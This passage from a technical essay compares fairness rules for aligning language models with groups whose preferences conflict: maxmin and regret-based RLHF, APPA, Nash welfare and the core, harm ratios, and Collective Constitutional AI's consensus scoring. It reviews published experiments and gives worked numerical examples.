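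They attribute the gap to a majority dominating two minorities, but each group had exactly 20 raters, so group size can't explain it. The single model was also less accurate overall than a coin toss, which suggests it was poor even for a pooled reward model. The experiment supports separate reward models for conflicting tastes, but they did not train a policy, so it doesn't test how a developer should use those models.

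### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Developers often don't know which annotators belong in the same group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with expectation-maximisation, a standard iterative method. The algorithm starts with one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the model under which that person's choices are most probable. It then refits each model on the comparisons of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The data must record who made each comparison, and the developer chooses the number of groups in advance.

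The policy is trained on

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. In each round, the algorithm calculates the current policy's average reward for every group, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that one. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When another group falls to the bottom, the next update is for that group.

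The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maxmin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

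The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. It paired groups with opposite preferences: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For the schoolchild and PhD pair, the clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds.

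A single reward model predicted the minority's choices poorly once the groups were unequal in size. Its accuracy for the second group was 70.4% when the groups were equal, 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and 42.0% when it was ten times as large. The trained policies showed a similar pattern. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose a policy's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B. The second group in each pair is the minority in the 10:1 column.

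| Groups | Maxmin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild / PhD student | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / thorough | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority gains 10 to 15 percentage points over the 10:1 policies, and the majority loses nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues report only one maxmin result for each pair and describe training data with equal groups, so the 1:1 column is probably the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points if each prompt gave one verdict. The minority lost to the original model in all three 10:1 tests, which is better evidence than any single figure.

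The maxmin policy also beat the original model for both groups in every pair, even though the groups supposedly wanted opposite things. Some of the improvement must therefore be in qualities that both groups liked, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much the majority would have to give up if the groups' preferences really conflicted.

A small group also supplies less data, which makes its reward model less accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data fell. It proposes learning traits shared across groups so that a small group can benefit from larger groups' comparisons. The maxmin objective guarantees a minimum only for the estimated rewards, and those estimates are likely to be least accurate for the groups that most need the guarantee.

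### Regret and softer floors

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, replace the lowest reward with the largest regret. They also infer groups by expectation-maximisation, but give each annotator a probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to one. They train a separate policy for each group by DPO, weighting every comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that group.

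These policies make it possible to calculate regret without a reward model. If $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy for group $k$ under the KL penalty, the group's reward for a response is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_k^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one policy's expected reward is subtracted from another's:

$$R_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_k^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_k^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]\Big)$$

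The practical algorithm trains one shared policy for a few batches, calculates each group's regret, gives more weight to groups with high regret, and repeats. A variant saves compute by skipping the extra training and mixing the groups' policies in fixed proportions. Finding the best proportions then means solving a small zero-sum game, which standard methods can do.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the shared policy on international survey questions, with 1,500 simulated users whose answers followed the distributions for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret of any inferred group fell from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 under the shared policy, which left the other three groups with no regret. On a second dataset, built from personality questionnaires, the largest regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44, while another group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. They do not report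 average reward. The mean regret across groups, calculated from their figures, fell from 0.99 to 0.43 on the first dataset and from 1.40 to 1.30 on the second. Changes in average reward cannot be inferred from these means, because a group that does better than under its own policy is counted as having zero regret.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, aim for a compromise between the average and the minimum. They work in a federated setting, where each group keeps its preference data private and sends back only scores for the model's answers. Their starting point is an existing family of rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$ of $N$ groups:

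$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, this becomes the minimum, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero, it becomes the average. APPA replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a separate weight for each group, which depends on a running average of how well the policy has served that group. A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, but every group keeps some weight. When the scores are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average.

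Srewa and colleagues tested this on survey questions with three small open models, from 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers and was scored for each group on how well its ranking agreed with that group's predicted ranking. Each cell below gives the average score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group.

| Groups and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
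|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

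Compared with training on the average, training on the minimum raised the worst group's score in all six tests and lowered the average in three. APPA had the highest average in five tests and the highest worst-group score in four. The average weights each group equally regardless of size, so it isn't the average welfare of the population.

In a second task, the models predicted how a group's answers would be distributed. APPA usually did best here too, but on the US data the smallest model had a higher average score with the minimum rule (0.823) than with APPA (0.780). With the two larger models, training on the minimum gave the worst-off group a slightly lower score than training on the average in three of four tests. By definition, no policy gives the worst-off group a higher score than the maxmin policy, so training evidently failed to find that policy in those runs. Srewa and colleagues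 suggest that learning may stall when each update uses only one group. APPA's advantage may therefore come partly from easier training. The scores in both tasks measure closeness to a model's predictions of survey answers, and nobody rated any text.

### Who sets the floor, and on what scale

The maxmin rule ignores the size of groups. If B were 1% of the population instead of 30%, the rule would still always answer *c*, and average welfare would be 0.6 rather than a possible 0.99. A small group with unusual tastes can lower everyone else's welfare even further. Suppose 1% of people care only about a fourth response, *d*, which is worth nothing to A or B. The maxmin policy then answers *d* 37.5% of the time and *c* the rest of the time, which gives everyone 0.375, down from 0.6 for A and B.

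An egalitarian can reply that ignoring group size is what protects minorities, and that the example is alarming only because *d* is useless to everyone else. This reply is fair when the small group has a serious need, but less convincing when the group is an artefact of the clustering or simply hard to please. The rule therefore depends heavily on who counts as a group. Some fixes soften the problem, but each weakens the guarantee for some group that may have deserved it. A developer can set a minimum group size, or use weights like APPA's, which give the worst-off group more influence but not all of it. The KL penalty also helps if the reference policy rarely produces *d*.

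The dependence on the utility scale is harder to avoid because comparisons don't determine the zero point of a group's rewards. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm compares the learned rewards without first putting them on a common scale, so its choice of the worst-off group may partly depend on the arbitrary zero points set in training. Minimax regret solves the zero-point problem but, like the average, still gives more influence to groups that choose more consistently.

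One reply is to fix the scale by convention, as the example does. Putting every group on a scale from 0 to 1 means assuming that they all have the same amount at stake. This assumption is sometimes false, but it is easy to state and criticise. APPA's scores also run from 0 to 1, because they measure agreement with a group's answers. They can therefore be compared as measures of agreement, but the same amount of disagreement may matter much more to one group than to another.

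Even with a scale that everyone accepts, the floor gives group A grounds to object to always answering *c*. A makes up 70% of the population, so its proportional share is 0.7, but it gets 0.6. B no longer has a complaint, because it also gets 0.6, twice its share of 0.3.

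## The case for proportional influence: Nash welfare, the core and harm ratio

Some mixtures of *a* and *c* give both groups at least their proportional shares. People who think a group's influence should match its size want such a policy.

Current methods can give groups influence far out of proportion to their size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a population split into groups of almost equal size, each of which has its own favourite response and is indifferent between the others. If one group is even slightly larger than each of the others, idealised versions of both RLHF and Nash learning always give that group's favourite.

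### Harm instead of envy

Envy-freeness doesn't apply to a shared policy, but a closely related test does. Suppose Sam envies Nora's basket of fruit, and the values of the fruits add up. Her basket is worth more to him than his own, so adding it to his would more than double his utility. When Nora had all the apples and half the oranges, adding her basket would have raised Sam's utility from 9 to 24. When she had the apples and he had the oranges, it would have raised his utility from 18 to 24, which is well short of double.

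So we can detect envy without looking into anybody's basket. It's enough to ask whether Sam's utility could more than double if the decision gave no weight to Nora's interests and left everyone else at least as well off. Ebadian and colleagues turn this question into a definition. An outcome $o$ has an **individual harm ratio** of $\alpha$ if no two people $i$ and $j$ and no alternative $o'$ satisfy

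$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u_i(o') > \alpha\, u_i(o) \quad\text{and}\quad u_k(o') \geq u_k(o)\ \text{ for everyone else } k$$

A lower ratio is better, and the target is 1 or less. Sam's ratio is 12/9, or 1.33, in the lopsided division and 12/18, or 0.67, in the other. The ratio includes a factor of one half because almost anyone could do better if somebody else's wishes didn't count. Two people have a claim here, so Sam has a complaint only if he gets less than half of what he could have without Nora.

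With two people and additive values, a harm ratio of 1 is equivalent to envy-freeness. With more people it is stricter. Imagine three people and three cakes, where the first person likes only the first cake, the second likes the first two, and the third likes all three equally. If each person gets a third of the first cake, the second person also gets the second cake, and the third person also gets the third cake, nobody is envious. But if the second person's wishes didn't count, the first person could have the whole first cake and the third person could have the other two. The third person would be better off, and the first would have three times as much, for a harm ratio of 1.5. Ebadian and colleagues show that in larger versions of this example, an envy-free division among $n$ people can have a ratio as high as $n/2$.

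The definition refers only to utilities, so it also applies when everyone shares one outcome. If Alice and Bob always eat Italian, Bob gets zero utility, but he would get his favourite dinner if Alice's wishes didn't count, so no finite ratio is high enough. Bob can object to this without wanting to trade places with Alice. If they toss a coin to choose the restaurant, each gets an expected utility of exactly half their best, and the ratio is 1.

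But the individual version is far too weak for a chatbot. A member of group B who wants less of *a* can get that only by making every member of group A worse off, and the definition lets them set aside only one person's interests. A chatbot that always answers *a* therefore passes the test. It would also pass a version that lets a group set aside the interests of an equally large group, because B is smaller than A.

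The **group harm ratio** removes this limit. A group $S$ may propose to ignore any group $T$, of whatever size, but the more people it ignores, the more it must stand to gain. An outcome has a group harm ratio of $\alpha$ if there are no groups $S$ and $T$ and no alternative $o'$ that leaves everyone outside the two groups at least as well off and satisfies

$$\frac{|S|}{|S\cup T|}\,u_i(o') \geq \alpha\,u_i(o) \quad\text{for everyone in } S, \text{ strictly for at least one}$$

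The fraction is $S$'s share of the people involved in the dispute. For one person against another, it is again one half. For group B against group A, it is 0.3, so B has a complaint if it gets less than 30% of what it could have by ignoring A. $S$ and $T$ may overlap, so the same condition also detects inefficiency. If B can gain without anyone outside B losing, B can choose $T$ from among its own members, which makes the fraction 1.

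| Policy | Utility of A | Utility of B | Group harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| always *a* | 1 | 0 | unlimited |
| *a* 70%, *b* 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| always *c* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| *a* 25%, *c* 75% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1 |

Under the second policy, both groups get their shares, but B's utility could rise from 0.30 to 0.45 without lowering A's. Under the third, A gets 0.6, which is less than its share of 0.7 (70% of the 1 it could get if B were ignored). Under the last policy, each group gets at least its share, and neither could gain without the other losing.

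### Maximising the product

That last policy comes from a formula. The **Nash welfare** of a policy is the product of the groups' utilities, with each group's size as an exponent:

$$\mathrm{NW}(\pi) = \prod_u U_u(\pi)^{w_u}$$

Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would have if the talks failed. *Fair Stable Matching* (2026) notes that Nash welfare is the same rule with the payoffs from failed talks set to zero. Nash learning from human feedback is unrelated and takes its name from his work on equilibrium in games.

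Because the rule multiplies utilities, it weighs percentage gains against percentage losses. At the example's optimum, where A's utility is 0.70 and B's is 0.45, moving one percentage point of the policy's answers from *a* to *c* lowers A's utility by 0.57% and raises B's by 1.33%. Weighted by group size, these changes cancel exactly. When *c* is rarer than at the optimum, B's weighted percentage gain from the move exceeds A's weighted percentage loss, so the product rises.

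The main argument for Nash welfare is a chain of implications, for which Ebadian and colleagues give short proofs. The versions here use weighted groups. The first link is **proportional fairness**, which requires that no switch to another policy raises utilities on average, in proportional terms:

$$\sum_u w_u\,\frac{U_u(\pi')}{U_u(\pi)} \leq 1 \quad\text{for every available policy } \pi'$$

To see that a Nash-optimal policy $\pi$ has this property, replace a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its answers with answers from $\pi'$. The utility of group $u$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)U_u(\pi)+\varepsilon U_u(\pi')$. For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of Nash welfare then grows at the rate

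$$\sum_u w_u\,\frac{U_u(\pi')}{U_u(\pi)} - 1$$

If the sum were above 1, mixing a little of $\pi'$ into $\pi$ would increase Nash welfare, so $\pi$ would not be optimal. We can divide by $U_u(\pi)$ because the optimal policy gives every group positive utility. A policy that sometimes gives each group its favourite response has positive Nash welfare, so a policy that leaves any group with zero utility can't be optimal.

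Every proportionally fair policy is also in the **core**. A policy $\pi$ is outside the core if some coalition, with a share $s$ of the population, has an alternative $\pi'$ such that $s$ times each member's utility under $\pi'$ is at least their utility under $\pi$, and is greater for at least one member. Every member's ratio $U(\pi')/U(\pi)$ is then at least $1/s$, and at least one member's is higher, so the coalition alone contributes more than $s \times 1/s = 1$ to the sum above. Nobody else's contribution can be negative, so the whole sum exceeds 1, which is impossible if $\pi$ is proportionally fair.

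Proportional shares and efficiency are the two extreme cases of the core. If the coalition is a single group of size $w$, the core condition guarantees it at least $w$ times its best utility. If the coalition is the whole population, nothing is discounted, and the condition becomes Pareto efficiency.

Almost the same calculation gives a group harm ratio of 1. If $S$ had a complaint, each of its members would have a ratio of at least $|S\cup T|/|S|$, and at least one member's ratio would be higher. Together they would contribute more to the sum than the population share of $S\cup T$. Everyone outside the two groups would be at least as well off, so they would contribute at least their own share, and the total would again exceed 1.

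In the example, we need to check only the three responses, since the sum for a mixture is the average of the sums for its parts.

| Alternative | Group A's term | Group B's term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always *a* | 0.7 × 1 / 0.70 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always *b* | 0 | 0.3 × 1 / 0.45 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| always *c* | 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.70 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.4 | 1 |

*a* and *c* both come to exactly 1 because every outcome a Nash-optimal lottery uses must reach 1. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) note this in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, where they review the standard results for lotteries over shared outcomes. They also note that all Nash-optimal lotteries give people the same utilities, so a tie between two such policies makes no difference to anybody.

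The entries in the same table can also be read as prices, which perhaps best explains why this counts as proportional influence. For private goods, an envy-free and efficient division came from giving everyone the same budget and letting them trade. The Lindahl equilibrium is a version of this market for shared goods, in which each person faces their own prices and everyone ends up wanting to buy the same thing. Suppose A has a budget of 0.7 and B has a budget of 0.3. A pays the full price of *a* and 60% of the price of *c*, and B pays the remaining 40%. A splits its budget into 0.25 for *a* and 0.45 for *c*, while B spends its whole budget on *c*. Nobody buys *b*, because it costs 1 and B would pay only 0.67. Cookson and colleagues state that these equilibria are precisely the Nash-optimal lotteries.

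The core alone is less specific than Nash welfare. In the example, it contains every mixture of *a* and *c* that gives *c* between 50% and 75% of the time. The utilities of A and B range from 0.80 and 0.30 at 50% to 0.70 and 0.45 at 75%. Nash welfare selects the 75% mixture, the best of these for B.

The core can also be weak when many people have no stake in a question. Suppose half the population doesn't care about the moral question, so A is only 35% of the population and B is 15%. B's guaranteed share falls to 0.15, and a policy that answers *a* 75% of the time and *c* 25% is now in the core, although B is no smaller relative to A than before. The group harm ratio of that policy is 2, because the indifferent half loses nothing and B can therefore compare itself with A alone. B is 30% of the two groups combined, and 30% of the most it could get is twice what the policy gives it. Nash welfare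 picks the same policy as before, because the indifferent people multiply every policy's score by the same number.

### Which policies have to be available

Ebadian and colleagues prove that a Nash-optimal outcome exists and has a group harm ratio of 1 whenever the set of achievable utilities is compact and upper convex. Compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own limits, so there is a best policy rather than an endless series of slightly better ones. Upper convex means that, for any weighted average of two achievable combinations of utilities, some available outcome gives everyone at least as much. The step of the proof that replaced a fraction of the policy's answers relied on upper convexity.

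A chatbot that can give any mixture of a finite list of responses meets both conditions, since the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts. A developer who wants to stay near the reference policy can also meet them. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as reward maximisation within a KL constraint. The set of policies within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy is convex, since a mixture of any two of them is also within that distance. The guarantee then holds relative to that set, so Group B gets 30% of the utility of its best policy within the limit, which may be much less than 30% of the utility it could get without the limit.

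The argument still works with a KL penalty in place of a fixed limit. If training maximises the logarithm of Nash welfare minus the penalty, no policy at least as close to the reference can have higher Nash welfare, because it would then score higher on the training objective. So the guarantee applies among all policies no further from the reference than the trained one.

In practice the training signal would be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with weights of $w_u/U_u(\pi)$ that the developer keeps updating. At the optimum in the example, the weights are 1 for A and 0.67 for B. If B's utility fell to 0.1, its weight would rise to 3. The maxmin rule would shift weight more abruptly, giving all of it to B as soon as B was behind. The developer has to take the logarithm of each group's average utility, rather than average the logarithms of its utilities from individual answers. If the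 logarithms were averaged, a single possible answer worth nothing to B would make the score negative infinity, so the policy could never answer *a*.

A real model is a neural network rather than a list of responses, and the set of policies that one network can represent needn't be convex. In *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022) address this problem for prediction models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. Every organisation gets the same model, much as users of a shared chatbot do. They prove that maximising the product of utilities finds a model in the core when the training losses are convex, as in linear and logistic regression. For neural networks they prove only an approximate version, which compares the model with others that have similar parameters, so a coalition might still prefer a very different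 network. A developer could avoid the convexity problem by keeping two trained models and choosing between them at random, but would then have to run both. All of this assumes that the utilities are known, whereas a developer has to estimate them from finite feedback.

### Leaving the answer to chance

None of the three responses alone gives both groups their proportional shares, so no rule that must pick one response to this question can do so.

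An obvious objection to mixtures is that each person receives only a single answer drawn from them. A member of B who asks the question once has a one-in-four chance of an answer worth nothing to them, and the fairness of the odds may not console them. This matters most when the stakes of a single answer are high and the person won't ask again. It is also odd for a model to take A's side on a moral question one day and offer a compromise the next. A user who notices may reasonably conclude that the model has no view or isn't being honest with them.

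I think most of the force of this objection depends on looking at one question at a time.

Group utility is an average over everything people ask, so a developer can often divide the questions between answers instead of choosing each answer at random. If a thousand contested questions have the same values as in the example, a model that always answers *a* to 250 of them and *c* to the other 750 produces the same utilities of 0.70 and 0.45. Each question then has a stable answer, though someone still has to decide which 250 get *a*.

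The division is easier when the groups care about different things. Suppose two questions come up equally often, A cares nine times as much about the first as about the second, and B the reverse. Taking A's side on the first and B's side on the second gives each group 0.9 of its maximum utility. This policy is Nash-optimal and requires no randomization.

Some people would define influence as control over the lottery's probabilities. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a version of the core in which coalitions control shares of a policy's probability instead of its utility, and proves that a Nash-optimal lottery can fall outside it. In the example, the Nash-optimal policy never gives B's favourite response. Someone who wants each group to control its own share of the probability might prefer a policy that gives *a* 70% of the time and *b* 30%. This policy is inefficient,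 but each group visibly controls some of the answers.

### Where zero lies, and why scale doesn't matter

Multiplying all of one group's utilities by a constant multiplies every policy's Nash welfare by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Dividing B's utilities by five changed the results of both maxmin and minimax regret, but Nash welfare still selects 25% *a* and 75% *c*. Adding a constant to a group's utilities, however, changes the percentages. Nash welfare therefore needs a zero point for each group but no common unit, the reverse of average welfare.

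The next table shows how much the zero point matters. Its utilities are all on the original scale, so that the rows are comparable.

| Zero point | Nash-optimal policy | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst response among *a*, *b* and *c* | *a* 25%, *c* 75% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A fourth response, worth −1 to both groups | *a* 67%, *c* 33% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| A reference policy that gives *a*, *b* and *c* equally often | *a* 3%, *c* 97% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
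| A reference policy that gives *a* 80%, *b* 10% and *c* 10% | *a* 71%, *c* 29% | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The most uncomfortable result is in the second row, where B loses more than half its utility after we add an insult that everyone hates and the policy never uses. Compared with the insult, even *a* seems tolerable to B, so B's losses from *a* are small in percentage terms.

Using the reference policy as zero avoids that problem and fits the bargaining model, where zero is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. But it favors whichever group the reference policy already favors. If the text a model learned from mostly favors A, B starts with little to bargain with, and the last row leaves it well below its share of 0.3. The guarantees then cover only gains over the reference policy, among policies that make neither group worse off than it does. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021)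 studies groups that learn from each other's trials, and sets zero at the best a group could do without anyone else's information. This works when pooling data helps everybody, but it's useless for a pure conflict of values, because A and B would each do best with a model of their own and no shared policy offers either of them a gain.

The utilities must also be gains rather than losses. Cookson and colleagues study decisions that impose losses, such as where to put a landfill, and argue that the usual core makes no sense there because a coalition that picks its own outcome shifts losses onto everyone else. Putting a minus sign in front of the losses doesn't fix this problem.

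Indifference to scale is attractive when a group's feedback is hard to interpret. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues imagine three data contributors, the third with data too noisy for any model to fit. One model gives them losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another gives losses of 10, 10 and 900. Both the average and the maxmin rule select the second model, which multiplies the first two contributors' losses by ten to reduce the third's by 10%. The researchers argue that the first model is fairer, and that rules based on proportions are less sensitive to one large loss.

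The drawback is that Nash welfare doesn't account for real differences in what is at stake. If the question is a matter of safety for B and a matter of taste for A, multiplying B's utilities by ten to reflect this doesn't change the optimal policy. The shape of a group's preferences does affect the result, though not always in a way that seems fair. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example in which two people divide a pie and one is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of their slice. The product of their utilities is highest when the risk-averse person gets only a third. Similarly, a group that finds compromise harder to accept gets less of it. If A valued the compromise at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the Nash-optimal policy would give *c* 60% of the time instead of 75%, and B's utility would fall from 0.45 to 0.36.

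*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four conditions that single out Nash's solution for two people: efficiency, equal treatment of both people, invariance to how each person's utility is scaled, and invariance to removing options nobody chose. The last condition holds only if the zero point stays fixed, as the insult example shows. Someone who rejects scale invariance because they think stakes are comparable and should count has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

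### What people pick as a compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether ordinary people find the product more reasonable than the sum. They asked participants in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one case, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, but the second has the larger product.

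When the two rules disagreed, between 116 and 165 of the 216 answers in each version of the survey matched the product, and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. The product's lowest count came from the version without charts, where participants seem to have found the numbers alone confusing. Even when both rules agreed, only 56 of 132 answers in that version were right, not far above the third expected from guessing.

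The result is some evidence against treating the sum as the neutral default, but it supports Nash welfare in particular less than it may seem to. In the scenarios behind these figures, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, so the rules mostly gave different results when some group got almost nothing. In the example with medical visits, the maxmin rule also picks $51 for all. Moore and colleagues report that participants preferred the product to maxmin where the two differed. But all the groups were the same size, so the survey didn't test whether larger groups should have more influence, and asking for a "compromise" may have made people less likely to choose the sum.

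### Drafting a statement token by token

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) comes closest to an implementation for language models. The task is to write a statement on behalf of people who disagree. Blair and Larson treat the writing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A language model prompted with a participant's opinion stands in for that participant. The participant's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it.

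The method lists all the statements that can be built from a few candidate tokens at each step, then finds the lottery over these statements that maximises Nash welfare. This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard methods solve it reliably. To turn the lottery into a rule for choosing tokens, the method sets the chance of adding each token to the total probability of the complete statements that continue with it, divided by the total probability of all the statements still possible. Writing token by token in this way reproduces the lottery exactly, so the policy is in the core.

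Blair and Larson checked this on a toy problem with three possible tokens at each of four steps, or 81 statements, and simulated participants with varying degrees of polarisation. For every coalition, they calculated the largest factor by which it could raise all its members' utilities using its proportional share of the probability. A factor above 1 means that the coalition has a complaint. For the Nash-optimal policy, the largest factor stayed at 1 at every level of polarisation. As polarisation rose, the factor increased sharply for the statement with the highest total utility and more gradually for a uniform lottery. The theorem already implies the result for the Nash-optimal policy, so the test mainly shows how badly the alternatives do.

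The main obstacle is the number of possible statements. With three candidate tokens at each step, there are about $7\times10^{23}$ possible statements of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at once, which shortens the list and keeps the guarantee relative to the statements that remain. They also prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, because the shortened list may omit the statements that everybody would have liked.

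Using probability as utility means that a statement counts as ten times as good for a participant if their model assigns it ten times the probability, which is a strong assumption about how much people care. The logarithm of the probability is the more usual measure, but it is never positive, so it can't be used in a product of utilities. Blair and Larson compared average log-probabilities with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and described the correlation as still somewhat low.

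When a group needs a single statement instead of a lottery, the paper drops the core and searches for the statement that best suits the least satisfied participant. This search did better than the Habermas Machine on that criterion, but the comparison used the same measure the search was trying to optimise. The paper offers no guarantee for this case and recommends treating the output as material for further discussion, not as a decision.

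### A product score in a public constitution

A product across groups has already helped to decide how one chatbot was trained. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. After moderation 275 statements remained. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people in the published figure (slightly more than the reported number of participants). Each statement $s$ then got a "group-aware consensus" score:

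$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement's score is the estimated chance that a random member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the chance that a random member of the second group does. The team selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

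The score is much stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A statement that all 708 members of the larger group support and all 386 members of the smaller one reject scores zero despite its clear majority. A statement with 90% support in one group and 75% in the other scores 0.675, which is also too low to be included. Because the score multiplies the two groups' support rates, and neither can exceed 1, a statement needs at least 72.3% agreement in both groups.

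The score also doesn't deliver proportional influence, although it resembles Nash welfare. It gives the groups equal weight even though one is nearly twice the size of the other. More importantly, it is calculated for each statement separately. Suppose the constitution had ten places, and every candidate statement had the full support of one group and none from the other. Every candidate would score zero, so the rule couldn't choose between them. If a group's utility is the number of its statements included, maximising size-weighted Nash welfare over the whole list would give six places to the larger group and four to the smaller. The actual rule instead favours statements that both groups accept over those that divide them. This mattered less than it could have because participants mostly agreed, and the median statement scored 0.70.

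Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics. It matched the opinions of every part of the US political spectrum less well, by two to three percentage points, which they attribute to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. They didn't measure how well either model served the two opinion groups. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so even a proportional list of principles wouldn't have guaranteed proportional influence over the answers.

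## Guarantees that use only rankings: veto power and proportional shares

Average welfare requires a common unit of utility, Nash welfare requires a zero point for each group, and the maxmin rule requires both. Many economists and philosophers doubt that anyone can establish these, because there is no way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Those who share this doubt look for guarantees that depend only on how each person ranks the options.

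*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes this doubt precise. Suppose a developer infers a person's rewards from the policy that person would choose. Doubling those rewards, or adding a constant to them, explains the choice equally well. But if the developer adds up everybody's rewards, doubling one person's can change which policy has the highest total.

### Ranking policies by volume

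A voting rule could avoid the problem if each person ranked all the policies, but there are far too many to list. Alamdari and colleagues represent the policies as points in a geometric shape instead. They model the AI system as taking actions in a Markov decision process. For any policy $\pi$, $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run fraction of steps on which the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These fractions can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves. These conditions are linear, so the possible values of $d_\pi$ form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Each point in this state-action occupancy polytope corresponds to a policy.

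A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the fractions:

$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

The policies that a person prefers to $\pi$ therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through $\pi$. Just as a candidate's rank in an election depends on how many others the voter prefers, the rank of $\pi$ depends on the fraction of the polytope's volume on the preferred side of the cut. Rescaling the person's rewards doesn't move the cut, so the rank stays the same.

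For one question with three possible responses, the polytope is a triangle with *a*, *b* and *c* at the corners, and every point is a mixture. In the example, both groups value their three responses at 0, 0.6 and 1. If a policy gives a group utility $v$, the fraction of mixtures that the group prefers is

$$\frac{(1-v)^2}{0.4}\ \text{ if } v \ge 0.6, \qquad 1-\frac{v^2}{0.6}\ \text{ if } v \le 0.6$$

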